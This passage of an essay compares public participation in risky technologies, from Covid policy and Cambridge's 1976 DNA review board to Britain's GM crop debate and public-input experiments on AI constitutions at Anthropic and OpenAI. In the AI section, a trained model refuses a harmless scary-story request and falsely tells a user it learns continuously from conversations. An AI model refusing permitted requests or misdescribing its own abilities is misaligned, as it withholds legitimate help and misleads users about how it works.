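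By the end of 2022, Taiwan had recorded 65.8 Covid deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 61.5 in South Korea and 45.0 in Japan. Taiwan's rate also falls within the range of estimates for China, but the comparison is rough because Taiwan's figure counts confirmed Covid deaths over three years, while the Chinese estimates count excess deaths from all causes over two or three months. Taiwan's population is also older, so the same death rate reflects somewhat better protection. Even so, these figures do not establish that Taiwan's democracy made it much safer than China in the end.

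### Islands, SARS and success

Taiwan had advantages unrelated to participation. It is an island of 23 million people, which makes it easier to quarantine every arrival. Australia and New Zealand, two other democracies surrounded by sea, also kept the virus out for long periods. Geography may explain why Taiwan needed so much less coercion than China, but it can't be the whole explanation for keeping the virus out, since China did so for two years despite its long land borders.

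Taiwan's authorities had also learned from the 2003 SARS epidemic to act early and coordinate centrally, and the experience probably made people more willing to wear masks. Although SARS may explain why Taiwan, mainland China and Hong Kong all reacted strongly to Covid-19, it hit all three, so it doesn't explain why their responses differed. The governments of China and Taiwan could also trace contacts, run quarantines and distribute supplies, which many richer countries did badly.

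Hong Kong helps to separate the effects of secrecy from those of early success. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that its government tried to eliminate the virus and kept deaths low in 2020 and 2021, before a large epidemic in 2022. Of the 10,857 Covid deaths counted in *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality*, only 138 came before Omicron. China, Hong Kong and Taiwan have different political systems, but all three controlled the virus well and then suffered badly when Omicron arrived. This suggests that early success left them vulnerable, because vaccination seemed less urgent and few people had immunity from earlier infection.

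Democracies may still be better at noticing when a policy has stopped working. Australia and New Zealand gave up elimination in 2021 and Taiwan in spring 2022, while China continued until the end of 2022. China's delay fits Pei's account, in which the party wanted no trouble before its congress and nobody could safely argue for a change. Elections and a free press make it harder to punish everyone who asks for an exit plan, though they do not guarantee a good one.

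The comparison refutes the strongest version of the technocrats' claim, that a society can be safe from a pandemic only by giving up participation. Taiwan kept its elections, its free press and most of daily life, and for two years was about as safe as China. The comparison does not show that participation made Taiwan safer, because the two differ in too many other ways. Neither case provides much evidence about progress as the whitepaper defines it. Economic growth is a poor measure of technological capability, and the evidence from vaccines, the most relevant technology, is mixed, since China developed several of its own but kept better foreign ones from most of its people.

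The most useful comparison for China is a scenario in which the government kept the same early controls but planned its exit, vaccinating the over-80s, approving the best vaccines available and letting local officials prepare openly. Growth in 2022 would probably have been higher and far fewer people would have died. Participation would have been only slightly greater, since the plan would have required freedom to report problems rather than elections. China gave up participation and gained a great deal of safety in 2020 and 2021, but in 2022 the same suppression of dissent reduced both safety and growth. Taiwan gave up much less participation and ended with a broadly similar death rate. It too would have done better with an earlier vaccination campaign and a plan for reopening, neither of which would have required less participation.

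## Genetic engineering in Cambridge and Britain: participation at the expense of progress?

CIP's founders associated recent European Union policy with shared stagnation, in which a society gives up progress for participation. Europe's long resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops is an obvious test case. Britain held a large public debate about GM crops in 2003, and its farmers still grow none commercially. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents to judge the technique behind those crops, and Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

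### The scientists' pause

To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, often a bacterium, which then copies the gene each time it divides. In the early 1970s, the usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some of the genes that interested researchers came from viruses that cause tumors in animals. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying these genes could escape and spread cancer.

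In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking their colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one was giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and the other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange.

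The letter led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes a meeting of scientists, journalists and legal experts who discussed the conditions for doing the research rather than whether to do it. They chose to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Physical containment ran from P1, the least strict, to P4, the strictest. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the scientists it funded, and published them in June 1976.

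Nobody at Asilomar represented the people who lived near the laboratories. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, complained in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

### How Cambridge's review board worked

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in a newspaper classified ad that did not mention recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected, and in June a newspaper story about them reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard. He held hearings and asked why anyone would do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

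In July, the city council voted 5-4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. That 1976 account limits the moratorium to P3 and P4 experiments, whereas Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The council also asked for a citizens' panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

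The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), explained in a letter to the council how he chose the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would spend their time trying to sway everyone else. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and few who understood the subject were still undecided. He appointed nine residents:

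- the city's health commissioner, as chair;
- a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases;
- a public health nurse and social worker;
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors;
- a structural engineer;
- a businessman who had been mayor;
- a former city councilor;
- a member of a neighborhood citizens' committee;
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a program in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University.

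Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so Sullivan did not entirely avoid partisans.

Sullivan asked the board only whether the proposed P3 research could harm public health in Cambridge. The members could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' safety committees, and take questions from residents. They advised the health commissioner but could not stop the research themselves. The council had the legal power to act.

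The members met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day (2026). They wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Nobody could have met that standard literally, but in practice the members looked for precautions that would make the risk acceptable. They set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their task. They also thought they had an advantage over scientists, who might go easy on colleagues in danger of losing their grants.

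In December 1976, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work impressed them (*DNA Eventually*).

The council voted on February 7, 1977. Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, which failed, and then joined the other eight members in approving the recommendations, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977):

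- every recombinant DNA experiment in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for it;
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria, and the city banned anything that called for stricter containment;
- laboratories had to train their staff, write safety manuals, test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect escaped organisms in workers' bodies and report unusual illnesses;
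- each institution's safety committee needed at least one outside community member, whom the city's Health Policy Board should approve;
- a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories;
- violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facility.

### Research, safety and industry afterwards

The moratorium and its extension held up experiments in Cambridge for about six months. MIT already had a P3 laboratory, but Harvard's biologists had to borrow space there or go elsewhere until theirs was ready. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared delays in Cambridge and did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a biological warfare research center in Britain. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. The city didn't cause all of the delay,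 since Harvard would have had to wait for its laboratory to be built anyway.

Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis, in Cambridge or anywhere else. The city's extra rules don't explain this, because places without them were just as safe. By the late 1970s, experts widely agreed that the common laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonize a healthy human gut and that a little foreign DNA would not make it dangerous. The fears of 1976 were exaggerated, though it was reasonable to check them.

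In 1980, Biogen, a biotechnology company based in Switzerland, looked for an American site. According to Scheffler, who read its internal documents, its American scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. An investor warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit the company. But Biogen's finance chief preferred Cambridge because the city had already fought over recombinant DNA, and nobody could predict what neighboring towns would do.

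By then the city had repealed its rules by accident. Biogen pointed this out and helped the city write new ones. The company agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then shut down an expensive building at any time. In April 1981 the council voted 8-1 for the revised ordinance, which required an annual inspection instead. Vellucci, who cast the only vote against it, told The Harvard Crimson that such work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people (*Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

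Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighboring Somerville, which had no rules on this research because no university there was doing it. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981. One of the company's founders said he would swallow anything it made in the laboratory, but this did not reassure them. Somerville would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a ban, so the company left. It opened in Boston, where it met more opposition, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

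Vellucci had changed his mind by then. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled him saying in private that he would "roast" the company at its public hearing but wanted it in Cambridge for the jobs and taxes. The city had lost much of its manufacturing, and a 1980 state law limiting property taxes made new businesses more valuable to it.

Feldman and Lowe argue in *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) that the strict ordinance helped anchor the industry in Cambridge. Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, makes a similar case in *The Cambridge Model* (2003), though he is praising his own department's work. According to Cambridge Day, 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Yet a major industry also grew in the San Francisco Bay Area, where companies looked for towns with lenient rules. *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), MIT's summary of Scheffler's research,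 adds that local universities supplied much of the talent and some of the founders.

The universities probably drew companies to the area, and the settled rules help explain why they chose Cambridge over Somerville. The rules also helped companies borrow money, since banks making construction loans asked for proof of city approval. However, the industry did not want endless public debate. Its trade association later offered other towns a model ordinance that left approval to boards of health rather than public hearings.

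### Britain's GM Nation? debate

Seed companies used recombinant DNA to make crops that survive a particular weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe in 1996, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary beans. The timing was bad in Britain, where ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe during an epidemic of mad cow disease, and in March had to admit that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. By 1999, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. Several European governments were also refusing to approve new GM crops until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing them, an unofficial moratorium that lasted from 1998 to 2004.

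The British government held its debate, "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003. According to the New Statesman (2003), a board of supporters, opponents and undecided people oversaw it on a budget of £500,000. An organizer told The Open University that the board had to fight to double its original budget and get more time. Michael Meacher, environment minister until that June, called the exercise "parsimonious" and thought the government did not want too many people to take part.

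About 20,000 people attended 675 meetings and 36,557 sent in feedback forms, according to a press report in GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*. Other estimates range from 400 to 700 meetings, according to The Open University. The organizers also set up ten discussion groups of people with little previous knowledge of or involvement in the controversy. Each group met at the beginning and end of the process, so the organizers could see whether its members changed their minds.

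Participants were uneasy about GM crops, and few wanted farmers to start growing them soon. The official report found that attitudes hardened as people became more engaged, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reports that before any crops went ahead, people wanted more trials, firm regulation, clear answers about health and the environment, and benefits for society as well as producers. Many distrusted the government and multinational companies, and suspected ministers had already made up their minds.

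Enviweb's *British Public Says 'No' to GMO Crops* quotes the biotechnology industry's reply that "public meetings do not equal public opinion". The objection has merit because, except in the ten groups, participants chose themselves, and people who felt strongly had the most reason to come. Self-selection also makes the finding about hardening attitudes hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether learning about GM crops makes people more hostile or hostile people learn more about them.

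Independent evaluators checked the results against a survey by the polling company MORI, which interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people just after the debate. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported that only 36% opposed GM food. Greenpeace's *The politics of GM in the UK* (2003) says that 86% of the debate's participants firmly opposed growing GM crops in Britain. If both figures are right, opponents were about 11 times as likely as other people to take part (86/14 divided by 36/64). This estimate is rough because the questions differed and some people may have changed their minds during the debate.

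The survey did support the debate's less dramatic findings, and most of the public seems to have been cautious about GM food rather than hostile to it. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85% thought people did not know enough about the long-term health effects, and 79% wanted organizations separate from government to regulate GM food. But 45% thought GM crops could benefit consumers, and 56% thought they could benefit people in developing countries.

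The debate had little effect on what the government did. The EU decided which crops farmers could grow, and Britain could object only with new evidence of harm. Ministers relied on large field trials, which tested how the weedkillers used on GM crops affected wildlife. GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, and GM maize was better. In March 2004, the government accepted the maize in principle and opposed the other two. Bayer, which owned the maize, then withdrew it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

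### European law up to 2026

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003. A panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, without deciding whether GM food was safe. The EU had started approving GM products again in 2004, mostly for import. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, has been grown on a significant scale in the EU, mainly in Spain.

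In 2015, the EU let national governments ban a GM crop on their territory for reasons such as farming policy or land use, even after the crop had passed the EU's safety review. Seventeen countries opted out for all or most GM crops, as did four regions, including Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can make a small change to a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules also applied to gene-edited plants. After leaving the EU, Britain passed a law in 2023 to ease the rules in England for edited plants that breeders could have produced by traditional methods. The system for approving them opened in November 2025.

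The European Parliament approved a similar change on June 17, 2026. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) explain in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials have checked this, the law treats them much like any other plant. The second covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment and authorization. The lighter rules do not extend to organic farming, and edited farm animals and microorganisms have no equivalent route to approval.

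According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the rules will apply in 2028, about two years after they enter into force. At Parliament's request, the first category excludes plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides. Most GM crops grown elsewhere have one or both of these traits, so Europe will allow new kinds of crops while keeping its restrictions on the older ones.

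### What Europe gave up

The evidence that approved GM foods are safe to eat is strong. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that GM foods were riskier than conventional ones. It also compared long-term health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM foods since the 1990s, with those in Western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them, and found no pattern that suggested harm. Such comparisons could miss a small effect, but would probably have revealed a large one.

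The benefits vary more. A 2014 meta-analysis of 147 studies by the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, and the drop in pesticide use came mainly from insect-resistant crops. The National Academies committee found that insect-resistant crops reduced losses to pests, but saw no sign that GM technology had made average American yields grow faster than before. Farmers who relied heavily on one weedkiller also ended up with weeds resistant to it.

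Britain probably lost little by not growing the GM crops on offer in 2003. Two of the three were worse for wildlife in the trials, and British farmers needed insect-resistant maize less than farmers in warmer countries did. The greater loss may be in crops that nobody developed because Europe was a poor market for them, such as blight-resistant potatoes. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that European attitudes also discouraged African governments from adopting GM crops. African farmers had more to gain from them, though the losses in both cases are hard to measure.

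### Did participation cause it?

The moratorium began five years before GM Nation?, so the debate could not have caused it. The debate also did not stop the one crop the government was willing to accept. But participation includes more than official debates. Shoppers avoided GM food, supermarkets responded, and elected governments blocked crops that many of their voters disliked, including some that the EU's scientific advisers had judged safe. This is the best evidence for shared stagnation, because public pressure held back a useful technology with a good safety record.

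Here shoppers used the market to slow a technology down. This is awkward for CIP's scheme, which associates consumer choice with capitalist acceleration.

Distrust explains much of the pressure. People who had heard false reassurances about beef had reason to doubt reassurances about soybeans. Trade interests may have mattered too, since American companies sold many of the seeds and European farmers had little to lose from keeping foreign competitors out. But neither fear nor protectionism alone explains well why the EU kept importing huge quantities of GM soybeans for animal feed. Livestock farmers needed cheap feed and had influence, whereas few Europeans depended on growing GM crops.

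Late consultation made the distrust worse. By 2003, companies had developed the crops, asked for approval and nearly finished the trials, so people understandably thought the debate was for show. An earlier debate could have influenced which crops the companies developed, though it might not have overcome the distrust caused by mad cow disease.

### Why the two exercises ended differently

| | Cambridge review board | GM Nation? |
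|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before Harvard built its laboratory and before the industry arrived | After companies had developed the crops |
| Question | Could this research harm health in the city? | What do people think of GM crops? |
| Participants | Nine appointed residents | Thousands of volunteers and ten discussion groups |
| Time for each participant | Months of regular meetings | Usually one meeting or form |
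| Link to a decision | A council that could ban the research enacted its advice | The government promised to take its findings into account |

Timing affects how much room there is for compromise. Harvard could accommodate a stricter containment rule fairly easily in 1976 because it had not yet built the laboratory. A company with a finished crop can't easily turn it into a different one, so the public can only accept or reject it. Somerville's residents were in a similar position in 1981, when a company arrived with a building already in mind.

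Participants have reason to answer differently when they have the power to decide. Cambridge's residents could safely say yes with conditions, because they could expect the city to enforce them. At GM Nation?, ministers might have accepted a conditional yes and ignored the conditions, so participants who distrusted ministers were better off saying no.

But giving people power does not guarantee progress. The 2015 opt-outs gave national governments control, and most used it to keep GM crops out. Cambridge's council also came close to a ban, since the mayor wanted one and the moratorium passed by one vote. The months of study probably helped prevent one, as did the local benefits. Cambridge had two famous universities to protect and later gained jobs and tax revenue, while European shoppers thought GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

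The narrow question also made agreement easier, but it excluded some of what people cared about. A resident who objected to changing living things at all, or to companies owning them, got no answer from the review board. GM Nation? let people raise such concerns but had no way to resolve them. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to how they were organized, since people are more cautious about what they eat than about research across town. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

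Cambridge made a small, temporary sacrifice of progress for a lasting gain in participation. If the city had relied on the NIH guidelines alone, its scientists would have started some experiments several months sooner, but residents would have had no control over research in their city. Safety would have been about the same, as far as anyone can tell now. Progress after 1980 might even have been slower, because companies would have faced the kind of uncertainty that drove the Genetics Institute out of Somerville.

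The fairest comparison for Europe's policy is one of approving crops that passed a safety review, labeling the food and letting shoppers choose. Under that policy, crop technology would have progressed faster and food would have been about as safe, although wildlife might have suffered without limits on weedkillers. Voters would have had less control over what their neighbors grew, but farmers and shoppers would have had more choice. Europe's policy therefore fits shared stagnation fairly well. Britain's debate does not, because progress and safety would have been much the same without it, and the public would have lost only a chance to give its opinion.

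## Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

Cambridge's review board could attach conditions to genetic research because the city council had the power to enforce them. In 2023, CIP ran one exercise with OpenAI and another with Anthropic, each with about 1,000 Americans. It had no comparable enforcement power behind it, so it relied on the companies' willingness to listen. The Anthropic exercise produced a working chatbot, which researchers compared with one trained on the company's own rules. This comparison offers a rare chance to measure whether public input slows progress or reduces safety.

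### What Americans told OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) calls these exercises alignment assemblies, structured processes that gather public views to guide how people build or govern AI. The one with OpenAI ran for two weeks in June 2023. According to CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the participants matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would meet some participants and respond to the results, but it did not promise to follow them.

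Participants used a website called AllOurIdeas, where they chose between two statements at a time. Each statement described something people might want to ensure so that AI is safe for the public. CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including the five most popular.

The winning statement was that people should "understand fully" what AI systems are and how they work, and that over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". It scored 67, meaning that people chose it in roughly two-thirds of its match-ups. Because the statement combined two concerns, a vote for it could have expressed either. CIP emphasized over-reliance, and a later discussion with participants gives this reading some support. One participant compared chatbots to GPS, which has left people less able to find their own way, and saw herself "falling into that same trap".

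A call for enough regulation to make AI good for society came second, with 66. A call to scrap regulations and "let it run wild" came last, and CIP concluded that people reject a "Wild West". A statement that extreme would rank below almost any other, so the results by category are better evidence. CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories, and warnings about overbearing regulation did worst. The most popular categories were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern handling risks in general. Among the categories about specific dangers, misuse ranked highest.

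CIP had designed the survey to help OpenAI decide what to test its models for. At an OpenAI event, Siddarth explained that experts have to turn people's worries into tests, because nobody can simply ask the public to design them. The participants' main worries didn't fit this plan well, because testing a model can't show whether anyone is overseeing the company that built it. CIP also removed statements that nobody could act on, such as one that humanity "should not be dabbling in AI". That was reasonable in a survey about testing, but it meant that participants could not vote to give up progress, one of the options in the trilemma.

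Six volunteers then met OpenAI at a roundtable. One was surprised to learn that a chatbot does not generally learn from what he tells it, and wished such facts were easier to find. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough testing and clearer explanation, and said it had already discussed the risk when it released GPT-4. It promised research and partnerships in line with CIP's recommendations, which included sharing data on how people use chatbots and showing that companies enforce their rules against misuse. It did not commit to any specific recommendation or name a decision that the assembly had changed.

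### How Polis finds agreement

For the Anthropic project, CIP used the Polis software, which the whitepaper calls Pol.is. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement, and Polis finds opinion groups by placing people with similar voting records near each other on a two-dimensional map. It then gives each statement a group-aware consensus score, which is high only if every group tends to agree with the statement.

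The nonprofit behind Polis explains the calculation in the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement:

(number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at 50% before anyone has voted, and keep a few early votes from producing a score of 0% or 100%.

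Suppose 120 people vote on two statements, and the software finds one group of 100 and another of 20.

| Statement | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 79% | 81/102 × 16/22 ≈ 0.58 |
| B | 98 of 100 | 2 of 20 | 83% | 99/102 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |

Statement B would win an ordinary vote, but Statement A wins on Polis by a wide margin because the small group's opposition lowers B's score no matter how much the large group likes it.

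This protects only the groups that the software detects. If it had put all 120 people in one group, B would have won again, by 0.83 to 0.79. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can change a lot depending on how the software draws the groups. Polis also groups people by their votes, not by age, race or religion, so a minority whose members vote differently from one another gets no special protection.

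*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the Anthropic project as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly right, since a statement backed by most participants could still fail if the smaller group disliked it. The scoring comes closer to giving each group a veto, so questions that really divide people drop out, even though these are often the ones a society most needs to decide. *Computing Consensus* (2026), an anthropological study of Polis, argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. In the case of Polis, that idea leaves little room for bargaining or for governing with a narrow majority.

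### Writing the public's constitution

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, with a method called Constitutional AI, which relies on a written set of principles (the "constitution"). A model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and is trained on the rewritten versions. It then produces pairs of answers, and a grader model picks the one in each pair that better fits a given principle. Further training rewards the chatbot based on these choices. Anthropic's employees wrote Claude's constitution using sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

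CIP and Anthropic replaced that text with one based on public votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The team included two of CIP's founders and Anthropic staff, so the people who ran the project also evaluated it.

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, who were roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Its tools did not allow the team to balance the sample by race.
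2. Participants voted on 21 starter statements and on one another's. After 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes per person. The paper gives 34, which matches the average per statement.
3. CIP removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
4. The team ranked these by group-aware consensus and took them from the top until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to make the cut was 0.723, which a statement would reach if about 85% of each of the two groups agreed with it.
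5. The team merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

### The researchers' own choices

The team was unusually open about how much of this depended on its own judgment. One such judgment was to admit only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this screening, many people had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assume that the screening did little to bias the sample, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But reading about a subject and discussing it is a much stricter test than having heard of it, so the participants represented Americans who were already interested in AI better than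 they represented Americans in general.

Seven of the 21 starter statements came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the starters made little difference because participants contributed so many other statements. Yet at least ten of the 21 are recognizable in the public constitution, including six of the seven from Anthropic. Participants might have suggested the same things anyway, since few people want a chatbot to be threatening or to endorse torture. But the team found that the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped by roughly 50%, and some of that overlap probably came from the starters.

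The team also kept the public constitution close to Anthropic's in length and style, because it feared the training might otherwise fail. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), acknowledges doubts about merging duplicate ideas, which gave an idea suggested by dozens of people no more weight than an idea suggested by one.

Compared with Anthropic's text, the public constitution puts more emphasis on being objective, showing all sides of a question, and serving people with disabilities. It more often describes behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid. Statements that AI should have emotions, or be an ordained minister, had too little support to be included. Two opposing statements, one prioritizing the common good and the other individual liberty, were left out because the two opinion groups disagreed about them.

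The researchers had marked eight of their starter statements as potentially controversial. Only one of these, about conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final text. The others include statements about free speech, marginalized communities and supporting democracy.

Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation in AI could cross party lines. On their index of polarization, which runs from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25, equivalent to a vote of about seven to one if nobody passes. But people can easily agree that a chatbot should be honest and that it should be kind. They are more likely to disagree about what it should do when honesty would be unkind, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

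### Two chatbots from 2023

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues call them the public model, trained on the public's constitution, and the standard model, trained on Anthropic's. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a cheap and fast model of the time, and were far less capable than today's chatbots.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
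|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

For the ratings, people talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. The difference in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. For harmlessness, the standard model did slightly better, and Huang and colleagues describe the difference as "only just" statistically significant. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. Anthropic's earlier account reported no significant difference. (The paper's table labels this measure "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but its text treats a higher score as better.)

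The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test asks questions that a model can answer only by relying on a stereotype. One question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is bad with computers, without giving any evidence. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with especially large improvements for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle on disability helped. The constitution has no similar principle on appearance, so its general emphasis on objectivity may also have helped by making the model more willing to say it couldn't tell.

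Another test compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. According to Anthropic, both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The public model scored two to three points lower than the other model on similarity to Americans of every political leaning, because people had asked for an impartial chatbot and it therefore declined more often to give a political opinion.

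Some principles had effects their supporters probably did not expect. One was to choose the "least scary" response, and when the researchers requested a very scary story, the public model refused while the standard model wrote one. Another was to prefer responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it was designed to learn continuously and became smarter with more data. That answer could easily mislead someone like the participant at OpenAI's roundtable who had thought he was teaching the chatbot by talking to it. Huang and colleagues suggest that organizers could avoid such surprises by showing participants examples of how a model behaves.

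These examples suggest that the models absorbed their constitutions, but they are anecdotes. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific constitution. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models. It later said this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. If so, the experiment may have understated how much the public's text could change a model.

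The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wrote in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, "We'd call this a success!" It hoped companies would build such processes into their main models.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In May 2023, shortly before the risk assembly, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. OpenAI's list of winners includes a project on African creative work and another that brought together vTaiwan, the group behind Taiwan's online consultations, and the British think tank Chatham House. In January 2024, OpenAI formed a team to incorporate public views into how its models behave, according to CryptoRank's *OpenAI Establishes Collective Alignment Team to Harness Public Insights for AI Development*.

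The team's main published result concerns the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. When OpenAI revised the document in February 2025, it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said that it wanted much broader public input. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave the results of a larger effort. OpenAI had recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

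Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each one, and explained the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Model Spec, but it had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because chance alone would produce agreement half the time if OpenAI compared answers two at a time. OpenAI also warns that the model doing the ranking was trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched the participants' for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

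OpenAI looked for changes that would close these gaps. In one approach, a model proposed amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and wrote the proposals, which allowed for more subtlety but was harder to do at scale. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some for the next version of the Spec, postponing others and setting some aside. It had decided beforehand that it would be less likely to change the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

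OpenAI had a fair reason for not simply adopting the crowd's preferences. Participants judged single answers, and a rule that seems harmless in one conversation can be dangerous in a billion of them. For instance, a person who wants help with one political message has no reason to think about the risk of automated persuasion aimed at millions of voters. OpenAI could have explained such risks to participants and asked them again, but its own staff weighed the risks and decided instead. This is level 1, input without control, on the Democracy Levels scale of Ovadya and colleagues.

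### Who wrote Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Public input had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

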